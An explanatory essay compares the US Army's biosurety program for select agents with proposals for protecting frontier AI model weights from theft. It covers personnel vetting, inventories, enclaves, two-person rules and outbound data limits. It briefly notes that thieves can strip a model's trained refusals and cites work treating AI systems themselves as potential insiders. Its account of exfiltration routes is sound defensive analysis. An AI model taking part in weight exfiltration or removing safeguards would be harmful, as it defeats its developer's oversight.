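# The US Army biosurety program as a template for securing AI model weights

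## Where biological surety came from and why it bears on model weights

Biological surety, usually shortened to biosurety, is the US Army's program for keeping dangerous pathogens and toxins safe, secure, accounted for and in the hands of reliable people. "Surety" is a military term for a program that combines these aims for one class of very dangerous material. The Army already had surety programs for nuclear and chemical weapons when it began biosurety after the anthrax letters of 2001. It set out the biosurety rules in Army Regulation 50-1 (AR 50-1), *Biological Surety* (2008). The program is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI developers now face a similar security problem with the weights of their most capable models. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

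Biosurety covers select agents, which are pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer US law restricts. They include the Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. *Army Biosurety Program*, an undated public account by the US Army, divides the work into four parts. Physical security keeps unauthorized people away from the agents. Biosafety means following laboratory procedures that stop the agents from infecting staff or escaping. Agent accountability means keeping accurate inventory records, with audits that can reveal a theft, a loss or an unexplained surplus. Personnel reliability means screening people before they get access and monitoring them afterwards, to make sure they are stable, trustworthy and competent.

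The Army concedes that few of these ideas were new to its laboratories. They should be run as one program because each leaves a gap that another can fill. For example, a locked door does not stop a scientist who has the key, and vetting the scientist does not establish how many vials are in the freezer.

### From laboratory safety to surety

For decades the Army's rules for pathogens dealt mainly with accidents. It held its first biological safety conference in 1955 and repeated it every year for three decades. Technical safety requirements for its biological defense research appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR 627) in 1992, and in 1993 the Army began requiring a formal biological defense safety program.

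In *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks of the New USAMRIID High-Containment Facilities*, the National Research Council (2010) reviewed the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), the biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The Council counted 205 infections that staff caught at work in the 1950s, 107 of them tularemia, and three in the 2000s. It credits better practices and equipment for the decline, though the end of the Army's offensive weapons program in the 1960s presumably also helped.

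Theft was hardly considered in any of this. According to the Council, people in the field recognized only by the late 1990s that the most hazardous pathogens needed to be secured against those with no legitimate use for them. Before 2001, no rule required a central database of the agents in the laboratory's freezers.

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and members of Congress. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The U.S. Army, citing the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, puts the cost at $23 million to decontaminate one Senate office building, $2 billion in lost revenue for the Postal Service, and as much as $3 billion to decontaminate postal buildings and buy equipment for sanitizing mail. Investigators came to believe that the spores came from USAMRIID, an Army laboratory, and the FBI's suspect was a scientist there,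 Bruce Ivins. The attacks that led to the biosurety program therefore look like the work of an insider, although the Army designed most of the program years before the FBI made its findings public.

The Army's Inspector General reviewed the service's biological laboratories in 2001 and called for the immediate creation of a biosurety program, built on military experience with nuclear and chemical surety. Other agencies were finding similar weaknesses. The *Interagency Summary Report on Security Controls Over Biological Agents* (2003) drew together 27 reports from six agencies, including one by the Army Inspector General. Twenty-five reports raised problems with controls on personal access, 24 with physical security, 24 with inventory and only nine with training. These totals cover all six agencies, not just the Army, but the three most common problems closely match three of the four parts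 of biosurety.

The Vice Chief of Staff, the Army's second-ranking officer, then issued guidance to establish the program. The headquarters operations staff introduced it in stages through interim messages, and the Army considers it implemented by 2005. This gradual start explains why published accounts disagree about the date. *Implementation of biosurety systems in a Department of Defense medical research laboratory* (Carr, Henchal and colleagues, 2004) dates the new regulations to 2003, and the National Research Council gives the same year for the Biological Personnel Reliability Program, the part that screens and monitors staff.

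The Army replaced the interim messages with a permanent regulation, AR 50-1, on 28 July 2008 (that edition is now inactive). The timing was awkward because that week's news was that Ivins had kept his laboratory access until 10 July while under FBI suspicion. The Federation of American Scientists reported the two together in *Army Issues New Regulations on “Biological Surety”* (2008).

### The chemical pattern

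The Army modeled biosurety on its chemical surety regulation, AR 50-6, rather than on nuclear-weapons security, though the Inspector General did invoke nuclear experience. An Army briefing, *The Army Biological Personnel Reliability Program* (April 2009), names AR 50-6 as the basis for both biosurety as a whole and its personnel program. An edition dated June 2001 was in force when the anthrax letters arrived, so the Army already had a working model.

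The documents support the briefing. The U.S. Army's *Chemical Surety* (2008), the revised AR 50-6, carries the same date as AR 50-1, and the same headquarters staff was responsible for both. Both purpose clauses require that the material be "safeguarded against theft, loss, diversion, or unauthorized access or use", and the rest of their wording is nearly identical. The biological regulation's full title, *AR 50–1 Nuclear and Chemical Weapons and Materiel Biological Surety*, places it in the chemical regulation's series. Both programs screen people through the same steps in the same order: an initial interview, a review of personnel records, a review of security records, a medical evaluation, a drug test, and a certifying official's decision. Officials in both programs record the result on the same form.

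The U.S. Army's chemical and biological surety programs both drew on nuclear surety, but the nuclear program also borrowed from the chemical one. In one revision of its nuclear surety regulation, the Army rearranged the nuclear personnel reliability program to align it with its chemical counterpart. By 2011, the Army described the purpose of personnel reliability in a single sentence covering nuclear material, chemical agents and biological agents (Samuel, 2011).

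Inventory controls were harder to carry over to biological agents. An inspector can count warheads and measure nerve agent by volume. AR 50-6 therefore requires an Army headquarters office to set the maximum amount of chemical agent that each facility may hold, and it lists some thresholds in milliliters. But bacteria and viruses multiply, so a thief who takes a trace of a culture can grow more, and the vial left behind may look unchanged. Scientists also create new stock during ordinary research. The Army acknowledges that an inventory of organisms is harder to maintain than a chemical inventory, and it requires records of who had access to the agents, when and where, as well as records of the material itself. Toxins do not reproduce, so tracking them is more like tracking chemical agents.

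An infected worker can carry some agents home, so health monitoring serves a safety purpose as well as helping to judge whether someone is fit for the job. The Army also had to fit its program to civilian law, because the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture regulate select agents, and the FBI runs its own risk assessment of everyone who gets access.

When the Army extended surety to biological agents, it kept its screening of people almost intact but had to rethink how it counted the material. This is a useful precedent for extending surety to model weights, because counting is also the part of surety that fits a computer file worst.

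### Model weights and the levels of protection

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, until the model performs well. The weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by a team led by Sella Nevo, explains that weights are worth stealing because they condense all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which for that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

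The thief also escapes supervision. A developer that offers a model over the internet can watch for misuse and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo points out that neither measure works after a theft, because the thief runs the model on private machines, where the developer sees nothing, and can remove the trained refusals with a little further training. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. By 2024, RAND had counted one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time.

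A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND nevertheless concentrates on the weights, partly because the architecture is much harder to keep secret. Many engineers must know it, and one of them could leak it from memory, which nobody could do with terabytes of weights.

To work out what protection would take, RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and estimated how feasible each would be for attackers at five grades of capability. They then defined five security levels, one for each grade. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 professionals who attack opportunistically, and Level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should defend against the standard operations of leading cyber-capable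 institutions, such as the intelligence services of major states, and Level 5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions. As a rule, the team introduces a safeguard at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks.

Level 3 names insiders explicitly, but they are also a threat at higher levels. RAND notes that a foreign service can bribe or extort an employee, or place its own candidate in a job. Its experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. They agreed much less about how feasible recruitment, physical intrusion and supply-chain attacks are, and their estimates diverged most for state attackers. The experts therefore disagreed most in the areas where a surety program would contribute most.

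Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted rules for Level 5. They published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded a year earlier. The standard is meant for an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The Task Force wants AI developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialized hardware. Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise this preliminary draft substantially. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, which does not mean that either company has adopted it.

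### How direct the link is

No published proposal appears to name AR 50-1, or biosurety in general, as the model for protecting weights. Thiergart and colleagues take their controls from NIST SP 800-53, a standard federal catalogue of security measures, and their rules for buildings from ICD 705, the directive for rooms where US agencies handle the most sensitive intelligence. For staff, they propose five grades of vetting and monitoring, which they describe as the closest private companies can feasibly come to government security clearances, though they leave open whether that is close enough.

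Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) considered a wider range of precedents in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. Their case studies include nuclear power plants, chemical facilities and contractors that hold classified information, and one of their suggestions is to give AI developers more access to government vetting of personnel. They left out biosurety because they chose regimes that apply mainly to organizations outside government, and AR 50-1 governs the Army. They also left out the federal select agent rules, which that criterion would not have excluded because the rules cover private and university laboratories.

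A third work, *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), does apply personnel security methods to AI, but to AI systems that might themselves act as insiders rather than to the employees who guard the weights. It also warns that many established personnel security practices have only limited evidence behind them, a concern that applies to any reliability program.

The case for comparing biosurety with weight security therefore depends on how similar the two problems are. In both, unlike in the theft of a warhead, a thief can take a usable copy and leave the original in place. The differences make weights easier to protect in some ways and harder in others. RAND treats the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice and block. Guards have no such advantage with a vial of anthrax. But commercial models have to be available online to customers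 at all hours, while laboratory pathogen stocks don't need to be accessible over the internet.

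## Deciding who may have access

The Army decides who may work with select agents through the Biological Personnel Reliability Program (BPRP), which had over 600 people enrolled in April 2009. Enrollment depends on the access a job gives, not on rank or profession. According to the U.S. Army, the program covers anyone with routine unescorted access to the agents and anyone who escorts others. It also covers the guards who control access, the staff who issue keys, access cards and lock combinations, and the drivers who transport agents without an escort. Someone who issues access cards could let a thief in without handling the agents. The closest counterparts at an AI company are the administrators who grant permissions on the servers that store the weights, and the company would miss them if it vetted only its researchers.

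### Screening and certification

Candidates first attend an interview, where they learn their obligations and are screened for anything that might disqualify them. Staff then check the candidate's personnel and security files and confirm that a current background investigation was favorable. A medical authority evaluates the candidate, who also takes a drug test. A certifying official appointed by the commander or laboratory director then reviews the results and decides whether to admit the candidate.

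All of this is in addition to the FBI's security risk assessment, which federal law requires for anyone with access to select agents. The FBI checks each person against a list of exclusions that covers, among others, people with a conviction or pending indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, users of illegal drugs, anyone ever committed to a mental institution, and nationals of countries that the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism. The assessment doesn't examine finances or membership of organizations. The Defense Science Board's *Department of Defense Biological Safety and Security Program* (2009), a review by a panel of Pentagon advisers, reports about 28,600 of these assessments, with very few failures.

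The BPRP's own standards go further. The certifying official must reject anyone with a current diagnosis of drug or alcohol dependence, anyone who abused drugs within 5 years of the initial interview, and anyone who trafficked in them within 15 years. Anyone who abuses drugs while enrolled or cannot meet the job's safety requirements is also disqualified. Other findings call for judgment, including alcohol-related incidents, older drug use, suicide attempts or threats, some medical conditions, and concealment of any of these. The Federation of American Scientists reported that AR 50-1 also lists personality traits that may disqualify someone, including "arrogance, inflexibility, suspiciousness, hostility".

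Many of these standards concern whether a person can work safely around lethal organisms, and a spy could meet nearly all of them. The background investigation is the step most likely to expose a spy, yet some certifying officials never saw its results. The Defense Science Board found that specialists elsewhere reviewed the investigation and told the laboratory only whether the person was eligible for a security clearance. Those specialists can excuse an old felony or past drug use, although the select agent law does not allow such exceptions. An official could therefore certify someone without knowing about a disqualifying conviction. The FBI's check should catch such a conviction, but the Board could not establish whether the two investigations searched the same databases. It recommended that certifying officials read the results themselves, as their counterparts in the nuclear program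 already did.

People also disagreed about how thorough the investigation should be. The cheapest cost about $100 and the most expensive $3,500. The Board doubted that the extra spending achieved much, and cited one year of figures from the nuclear program, in which 310 of 16,498 people failed. Of those who failed, 140 held critical positions, which require the most thorough investigation, and 170 held other positions. This is weak evidence, because the Board divided both numbers by the program's whole enrollment and not by the number of people in each kind of position. *Army Directive 2012-17* (2012) later revised the Army's rules on these investigations, and it overrides AR 50-1 wherever the two conflict.

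### Monitoring and removal

After certification, staff must report their own problems, and their colleagues and supervisors report any they notice. The medical authority reviews everyone at least once a year. The program also requires periodic security reinvestigations and drug tests, but as of 2009 the Army had suspended drug testing of its civilian employees in the program while it waited for approval to designate their positions for testing. Across the Defense Department, the Board found that some commands exempted civilians from testing, civilians at other commands volunteered for it, and contractors took tests only if their contracts required it.

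When someone's reliability comes into doubt, the Army can suspend them from the program while it investigates, and must eventually reinstate or disqualify them. It can also suspend someone for a prolonged medical condition, but only restricts their duties for a temporary one. Before disqualifying anyone, the certifying official must notify the person and accept a written explanation. The commander or director then reviews the decision, and the person may later apply to requalify. The Board knew of no rule requiring a laboratory to report a permanent removal to any central office, and it saw this as a serious gap. Someone removed at one laboratory might therefore find work with select agents at another.

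### The case of Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins, the Fort Detrick microbiologist whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters, killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to indict him, so the case never went to trial. A federal judge later authorized a panel of nine, most of them psychiatrists, to examine his mental health records and draw lessons from them.

The panel concluded in 2011 that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented" (KUNC, 2011). The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reports that Ivins had sought psychiatric treatment as early as 1978, two years before he started at the Army laboratory. ProPublica reported that the panel believed he had a diagnosable mental illness when the Army hired him and that this should have kept him from getting a secret clearance. The information was in his medical record, available to personnel "had it been pursued" (panel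 report, quoted by Good Morning America). The panel's 14 recommendations included closer scrutiny of medical records and a rule that nobody gets a clearance without consenting to the release of those records (The Washington Times, 2011).

The years after the 2001 anthrax letters are a fairer test of the BPRP than the letters themselves, because the program did not exist when they were sent. The Army did badly in those years. It granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004 and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009, CBS News reported. Investigators had begun to suspect him as early as 2004, but the FBI questioned none of his mental health providers until July 2008.

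Reports at the time said he lost access on 10 July 2008, but CBS News later gave earlier dates. It reported that in November 2007, after the FBI raided his house, the Army revoked his access to the strain used in the attacks, and that in March 2008 it suspended his access to all laboratories after he failed to report an accident immediately. If CBS is right, an FBI search and a safety lapse prompted the Army to act, rather than its own reliability screening.

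The panel worked in hindsight, starting with a man the FBI had already identified. Its members did not try to construct a profile of a bioterrorist, and none believed that such a profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). An employer cannot learn from their findings how many harmless scientists have a similar psychiatric history.

The case against Ivins is also open to some doubt. In 2011 the National Research Council reviewed the biological, physical and chemical evidence, but not the behavioral evidence. The blog emptywheel (2011) quotes the council's finding that a flask of spores at USAMRIID, which was central to the FBI's case, was not the immediate source of the material in the letters. If the spores in the letters did originate in that flask, someone must have grown and purified at least one further batch. The laboratory evidence alone therefore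 does not establish who prepared the letters.

### The problem of rare insiders

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when the people it looks for are very rare. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements of the BPRP. Suppose that 600 people are enrolled and one of them is a malicious insider. Suppose also that screening catches 80% of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The expected number of flags is then

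0.8 + (599 × 0.05) ≈ 31

and only about one flag in 38 is correct. There is also a one-in-five chance that the insider is not among those flagged. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.13%, which is less than one innocent person in the whole program.

In practice the BPRP rejected far fewer people than this. The Defense Science Board put its failure rate below 0.1%, or less than one person in a group of 600. Such a high threshold for rejection spares innocent staff, but it probably also lets through any insider who has not left unusually clear evidence. A flag is a reasonable ground for an inquiry but a poor one for dismissal. The Army's use of suspension helps here, because a false alarm need only keep someone out of the laboratory while officials look into it.

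### Arguments over extending the program

In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert group that advises the US government, considered how widely such measures should apply. After more than two years of consultation, it advised against imposing them uniformly on academic laboratories, according to Berger, Roderick and colleagues (2014), in *Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research*. It had more confidence in strong local management and a culture of responsibility. ASPR's *Personnel Reliability*, guidance from the US health department's preparedness office, reports a more basic objection, that reliability programs designed for nuclear and chemical material don't suit pathogens because pathogens occur in nature and multiply.

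Only part of this objection applies to model weights. Copying a file is even easier than growing a culture, but nobody can collect a frontier model's weights from soil or a sick animal. Anyone who wants a particular company's weights has to get them from that company or from someone who already has a copy. Screening the people with access therefore closes off a larger share of the routes to weights than of the routes to anthrax.

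The Defense Science Board was also pessimistic about insiders. Its task force generally agreed that an insider could remove a pathogen unnoticed, and thought it would be hard to identify such a person even with extensive monitoring of employees' mental state. It considered four kinds of insider: a terrorist with a long-prepared plan, a sympathizer of a group that wants to close the laboratory, an employee under blackmail or financial pressure, and a disgruntled employee. It worried mainly about the last two, because terrorists could get most pathogens more easily elsewhere. A reliability program also has the best chance of noticing these two, since debts and resentment are easier to detect than a carefully prepared cover story.

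The Board nevertheless recommended keeping the BPRP. It favored additions such as more frequent interviews and background checks over intrusive monitoring of emotions, for which it knew of no reliable test. It also addressed the common fear that intrusive programs drive the best researchers into universities and industry. It pointed out that the National Security Agency employs many excellent mathematicians under very intrusive monitoring and offers them an effective assistance program. It added that the nuclear reliability program had run for 50 years without temporary disqualification carrying a stigma. These examples are only partly encouraging for AI companies, because an AI researcher who dislikes one company's vetting can often move to a competitor that requires less.

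### Sensitivity Levels for AI staff

The nearest AI counterpart to the BPRP is in the draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which would have companies assign every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Staff at every level would fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearance applicants. Obligations would increase with access. Staff at SenL-3 would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at SenL-4 would also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 would remain under some restrictions after leaving the company.

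| | BPRP | SL5 Standard, version 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | People with access to select agents, or control over that access | Every position in the company |
| Background check | Interview, file checks, background investigation and FBI assessment | Disclosure form for all; interviews with the candidate and references at SenL-4 and SenL-5 |
| Medical evaluation | At entry and at least yearly | None specified |
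| Drug test | At entry and periodically, with gaps for civilians | None specified |
| Reports by colleagues | Yes | None specified |
| Rescreening | Periodic reinvestigation | Every 18 months at SenL-1, shortening to 13 months at SenL-5 |
| Monitoring | Observation by colleagues, supervisors and medical staff | From periodic criminal checks and account audits to intensive monitoring of computer use |
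| Who decides | Certifying official, with review of disqualifications | Not specified |

Thiergart and colleagues leave the detailed vetting procedures and the criteria for judging candidates to a separate document, the SenL Framework, so steps missing from the standard may still be carried out in practice. The disclosure form might also ask about health and drugs. Government clearance investigations cover substance use and mental health treatment, according to Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*. But a question on a form is a weaker check than a test or a doctor's review, especially when the applicant has a reason to lie.

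Some of these omissions matter less for weights than they would for anthrax. Drug tests and medical evaluations are partly there to prevent laboratory accidents such as infections, which model weights cannot cause. A company can also record everything a custodian does on its computers, whereas the Army has no comparable log of what a scientist does at the bench. The lack of a medical review is harder to dismiss, because the panel that examined the Ivins case thought such a review would have kept him out.

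Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) proposes a simpler scale. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watchlists. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and an assessment of financial vulnerability and foreign influence. The BPRP holds everyone it covers, including guards and scientists, to the same standards, although the nuclear program, like this proposal, varies the investigation with the position.

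### What a private employer can find out

The Army can draw on federal investigators, while a company usually has to rely on commercial background checks, which typically cover criminal records and past employment. Gekker and colleagues point out that these checks cannot identify contacts with foreign intelligence services or vulnerability to blackmail. They cite the case of a former Google engineer, convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, as evidence that ordinary checks may not be enough. The experts they consulted ranked government-style background checks tenth among security priorities for cost-effectiveness, but did not place them in the top ten for importance.

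State law limits the vetting a company can do by itself. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies whenever an employer uses an outside firm's investigative report. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy. In Senate testimony cited by Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, said these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to its subject. Some openness is compatible with reliability screening, since the Army tells people when it disqualifies them and lets them respond, but a problem arises when the report would show a suspected agent what investigators know. Federal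 help with vetting could ease this problem by keeping the sensitive findings inside the government.

Thiergart and colleagues list as an open problem whether monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which both have strict privacy laws. They also list how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard.

That second problem affects much of the industry. Just Security cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It argues for judging these employees by their contacts and conduct, such as regular travel to a country of concern or continuing business ties there, and not by nationality alone. Excluding them would send many of the best researchers to foreign competitors. The military had a similar difficulty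 at its overseas laboratories, because US background investigations work poorly for foreign nationals in their own countries. The Defense Science Board's answer was to accept investigations by the local US embassy, which a private company cannot order.

Better access to records would still leave some insiders undetected. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are so hard to catch. It suggests that developers report both how they vet people for high-risk roles and any staff breaches of security rules, whether or not malicious intent was established.

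How well screening works also depends on which jobs a company considers sensitive. Suppose an engineer at an AI company hid a recording device in a conference room where executives meet. A background investigation could help only if there was something to find beforehand, such as debts or undisclosed foreign contacts. A drug test would probably be irrelevant. Colleagues might notice a change in behavior, which is a reason to include the Army's peer reporting in any AI program. But the Sensitivity Levels depend on access to models and critical infrastructure, and an engineer can enter a conference room without access to either. A company that wants to protect what its executives discuss would have to count access to those rooms when it assigns the levels.

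## Accounting for the material and containing it

A laboratory has to keep track of what people do with select agents once they have access to them. Biosurety calls this agent accountability, and its rules depend on whether the material is in storage or in use. Long-term stock sits in freezers, and every vial should have an entry in the inventory. Scientists grow, divide and destroy working stock from day to day, so a count of it soon goes out of date. The Federal Select Agent Program enforces the civilian rules. Its *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* makes no such distinction for toxins, which do not multiply, and requires a laboratory to record the quantity in every vial.

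Surety staff audit the records, and the laboratory takes a full inventory every year. After two certified people verify the contents of a container of rarely used specimens, the laboratory can close it with a tamper-evident seal and check the seal instead of each vial in later self-audits. The Federal Select Agent Program warns that inspectors may still open any container and count the vials. Central storage leaves fewer freezers to search and fewer keys to control.

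Moving an agent requires advance approval. The U.S. Army wants a complete record of each agent from the day a laboratory receives it until the laboratory destroys or transfers it. The Department of Defense's *Security Standards for Safeguarding Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2020) requires all military laboratories to enter their stocks in one database, which the Army maintains.

A vial count is better at exposing poor record-keeping than theft, because a thief who took only a trace and grew it elsewhere would leave all these records correct. A culture that doubles every hour grows about a millionfold in 20 hours. The Defense Science Board thought a worker who deliberately injected himself with a pathogen and walked out infected would be even harder to detect.

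### The unlisted vials at Fort Detrick

In January 2009 a spot check at USAMRIID found 20 samples of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus in a box listed as holding 16. The Army had tightened security at its laboratories the previous month in response to the FBI's finding about Ivins. The institute's commander suspended research on select agents, and from 4 February to 27 May staff searched all 335 freezers and refrigerators.

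Army officers said the search had found more than 9,200 unrecorded vials, according to CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab*. That was about 13% of the roughly 70,000 items the institute had catalogued. Most of the vials came from researchers who had retired or left. Some contained serum from Korean War-era patients, and others held the agents that cause Ebola, plague and anthrax. The institute destroyed about half the material and catalogued the samples it thought useful.

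The commander had expected something like this. In a memo quoted in Scientific American's *Army anthrax lab suspends research to inventory its germs* (2009), he blamed accounting errors, transcription errors and stocks that nobody had reassigned when their owners left. The institute's method of checking had also hidden the problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*, officials at the institute had started from the database and confirmed that they could find each listed item, which could reveal a missing vial but not an unlisted one. The Army wanted them to start from the freezers and match each item to the database.

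The officers also said that nothing in the catalogue was missing. This is only partly reassuring, because unlisted vials are the easiest to steal and the search could find only the ones still there. Three catalogued vials had gone missing the year before, and Army investigators concluded that someone had probably used them up without recording it. That is plausible, but a theft can easily look like a bookkeeping lapse. The Army's other laboratories reported no discrepancies in their own checks, so they did not carry out a full search.

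### Barriers and biosafety

Counting can miss a theft, so security depends heavily on keeping unauthorized people away from the agents. The Department of Defense requires three physical barriers around Tier 1 agents, the select agents the government considers most dangerous. A laboratory might use a locked room, a locked building and a perimeter fence. Guards can count as one of the barriers if they have no other duties. Cameras, lights and alarms do not count, because they cannot stop anyone.

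An intrusion detection system must also cover every area that gives access to a Tier 1 room, unless someone is in the room. Each laboratory sets the response time for its security force according to its own risks. If the force takes more than 15 minutes to arrive, the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until then.

Biosafety measures are designed to guard against accidents rather than intruders. Laboratories choose among four levels of containment according to how infectious an organism is, how it spreads, how severe the disease is and what the work involves. In high-containment suites, staff sterilize outgoing materials in autoclaves that have a door on each side of the barrier. Filters clean the air, and lower pressure inside keeps air from leaking out. The U.S. Army reported that potential exposures at USAMRIID fell over three years from about 16 to 4 per 1,000 people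 in its safety program.

These precautions fail if staff wrongly believe that an organism is dead. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, shipped anthrax samples that its staff thought they had inactivated, but some contained live spores. The error came to light in 2015. Army investigators who visited that August also found contamination outside primary containment in one laboratory, according to *Dugway Proving Ground Anthrax Shipment AR 15 6*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention inspected the site again and on 28 August suspended its registration to work with anthrax. Three days later the agency extended the suspension to all select agents.

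The staff sent the samples on purpose, so better locks would not have prevented the shipments. The mistake was treating dangerous material as harmless, which took it out of the strictest controls. AI companies could make a similar mistake. The draft SL5 Standard applies its strictest controls to models that pass capability thresholds set by each company, so a company that underestimated a model could leave it outside those controls.

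### Keeping track of copies

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory of weights cannot reveal a theft. A company can use a checksum, a short value calculated from the file, to confirm that nobody has altered the weights, but the checksum stays the same no matter how many times the file is stolen. An inventory can still find forgotten authorized copies, the digital equivalent of the vials at Fort Detrick, but only on the company's own machines, such as an old server.

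Evidence of theft therefore has to come from records of who opened the files and what left the network, and those records also need protection. In 2009 the Defense Science Board doubted that computers at biological laboratories were as isolated as they were supposed to be. At least two laboratories outside the Defense Department had wireless or remote connections, and staff at one large facility could monitor its infrastructure from home. The Board warned that an insider who controlled the access system could let in unauthorized people or alter the entry logs. An AI company faces the same danger if the administrators who can copy the weights can also edit the logs.

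Fewer copies and fewer users make the records easier to check. The Defense Department tells its laboratories to minimize both the movement of select agents and the number of people with access to them. This rule can be applied to model weights almost unchanged.

### Weight enclaves

The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, would also restrict how weights can leave. It proposes a company network with no connection to outside networks, containing one or more "weight enclaves". Any system that uses the weights directly must be inside an enclave, including systems for training a model, running it or studying its internal workings. Researchers elsewhere on the company network can send requests to the model and receive answers but cannot open the weight file.

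Only approved software may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Developers must test each program and sign it cryptographically, and the AI chips must verify the signature before running it. The weights should stay encrypted until they are inside the chip, so that an intruder who controls the host computer cannot read them.

The necessary hardware does not fully exist. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the host's processor, and that commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attacks. A thief might also extract data by combining approved operations that are each harmless on their own. Chips could possibly defend against this by accepting operations only in an approved sequence. Such features take years to develop, so the draft recommends that companies approach chipmakers early.

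The rooms resemble a Tier 1 laboratory but are built to stricter standards. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the protected material. Shielding blocks electromagnetic emissions, from which a foreign intelligence service might otherwise reconstruct information. Pathogen laboratories do not have this problem, because no one can obtain a pathogen from electromagnetic emissions.

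### The two-person rule

The SL5 Standard also relies on the two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to be present for a sensitive act or to approve it. The Defense Science Board was skeptical of this rule in laboratories. It estimated that a laboratory might need up to four available staff for each procedure and location to guarantee coverage. The second person cannot watch continuously in a cramped room, so a thief can wait until that person looks away. The two can also conspire. The Board thought an observer would probably notice someone preparing a weapon, but not someone pocketing a small sample.

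The Board preferred video to the two-person rule, provided that managers reviewed random samples and kept the recordings longer than the usual 30 to 45 days. A worker can see when a colleague has turned around, but cannot tell when someone is checking the camera. The Board did accept the two-person rule as a safety measure for some work with highly dangerous organisms or laboratory animals.

These objections have less force when the second person approves a computer command. The system can block the command until both people consent, for example by requiring a cryptographic key that is split between them, so neither has to watch the other. Thiergart and colleagues want this for sensitive operations on weights and keys, with at least one approver from SenL-5, the most closely vetted group of staff. They consider it especially important because private companies cannot vet people as thoroughly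 as governments can. The two people can still collude, and a busy colleague may approve requests without reading them.

The draft also requires two authorized people to be in the secure rooms at all times. That rule has the weaknesses the Board described, because one person could still distract or deceive the other while handling a drive.

### Limiting the way out

An enclave has to send out answers and research results, and a thief could try to hide the weights among them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose a hardware limit on how much data can leave the enclave each second, which works even if nobody notices the theft. They do not specify a rate, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the threat.

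The calculation is simple:

time to remove the file = size of the file ÷ outbound rate

Copying a 2-terabyte file out of a network takes about 23 days at 1 megabyte per second and about 6.3 years at 10 kilobytes per second. A thief could still profit from a model after 23 days, but after six years it would probably be obsolete.

The following figures, also illustrative, assume that the thief uses the entire allowance. Legitimate traffic would slow the theft down.

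| What leaves | At 1 megabyte per second | At 10 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| The full 2-terabyte file, from one enclave | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| A version compressed to a quarter of the size | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| A different tenth of the file from each of ten enclaves | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |
| A 1-megabyte document on training methods | 1 second | 100 seconds |
| A 32-byte encryption key | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |

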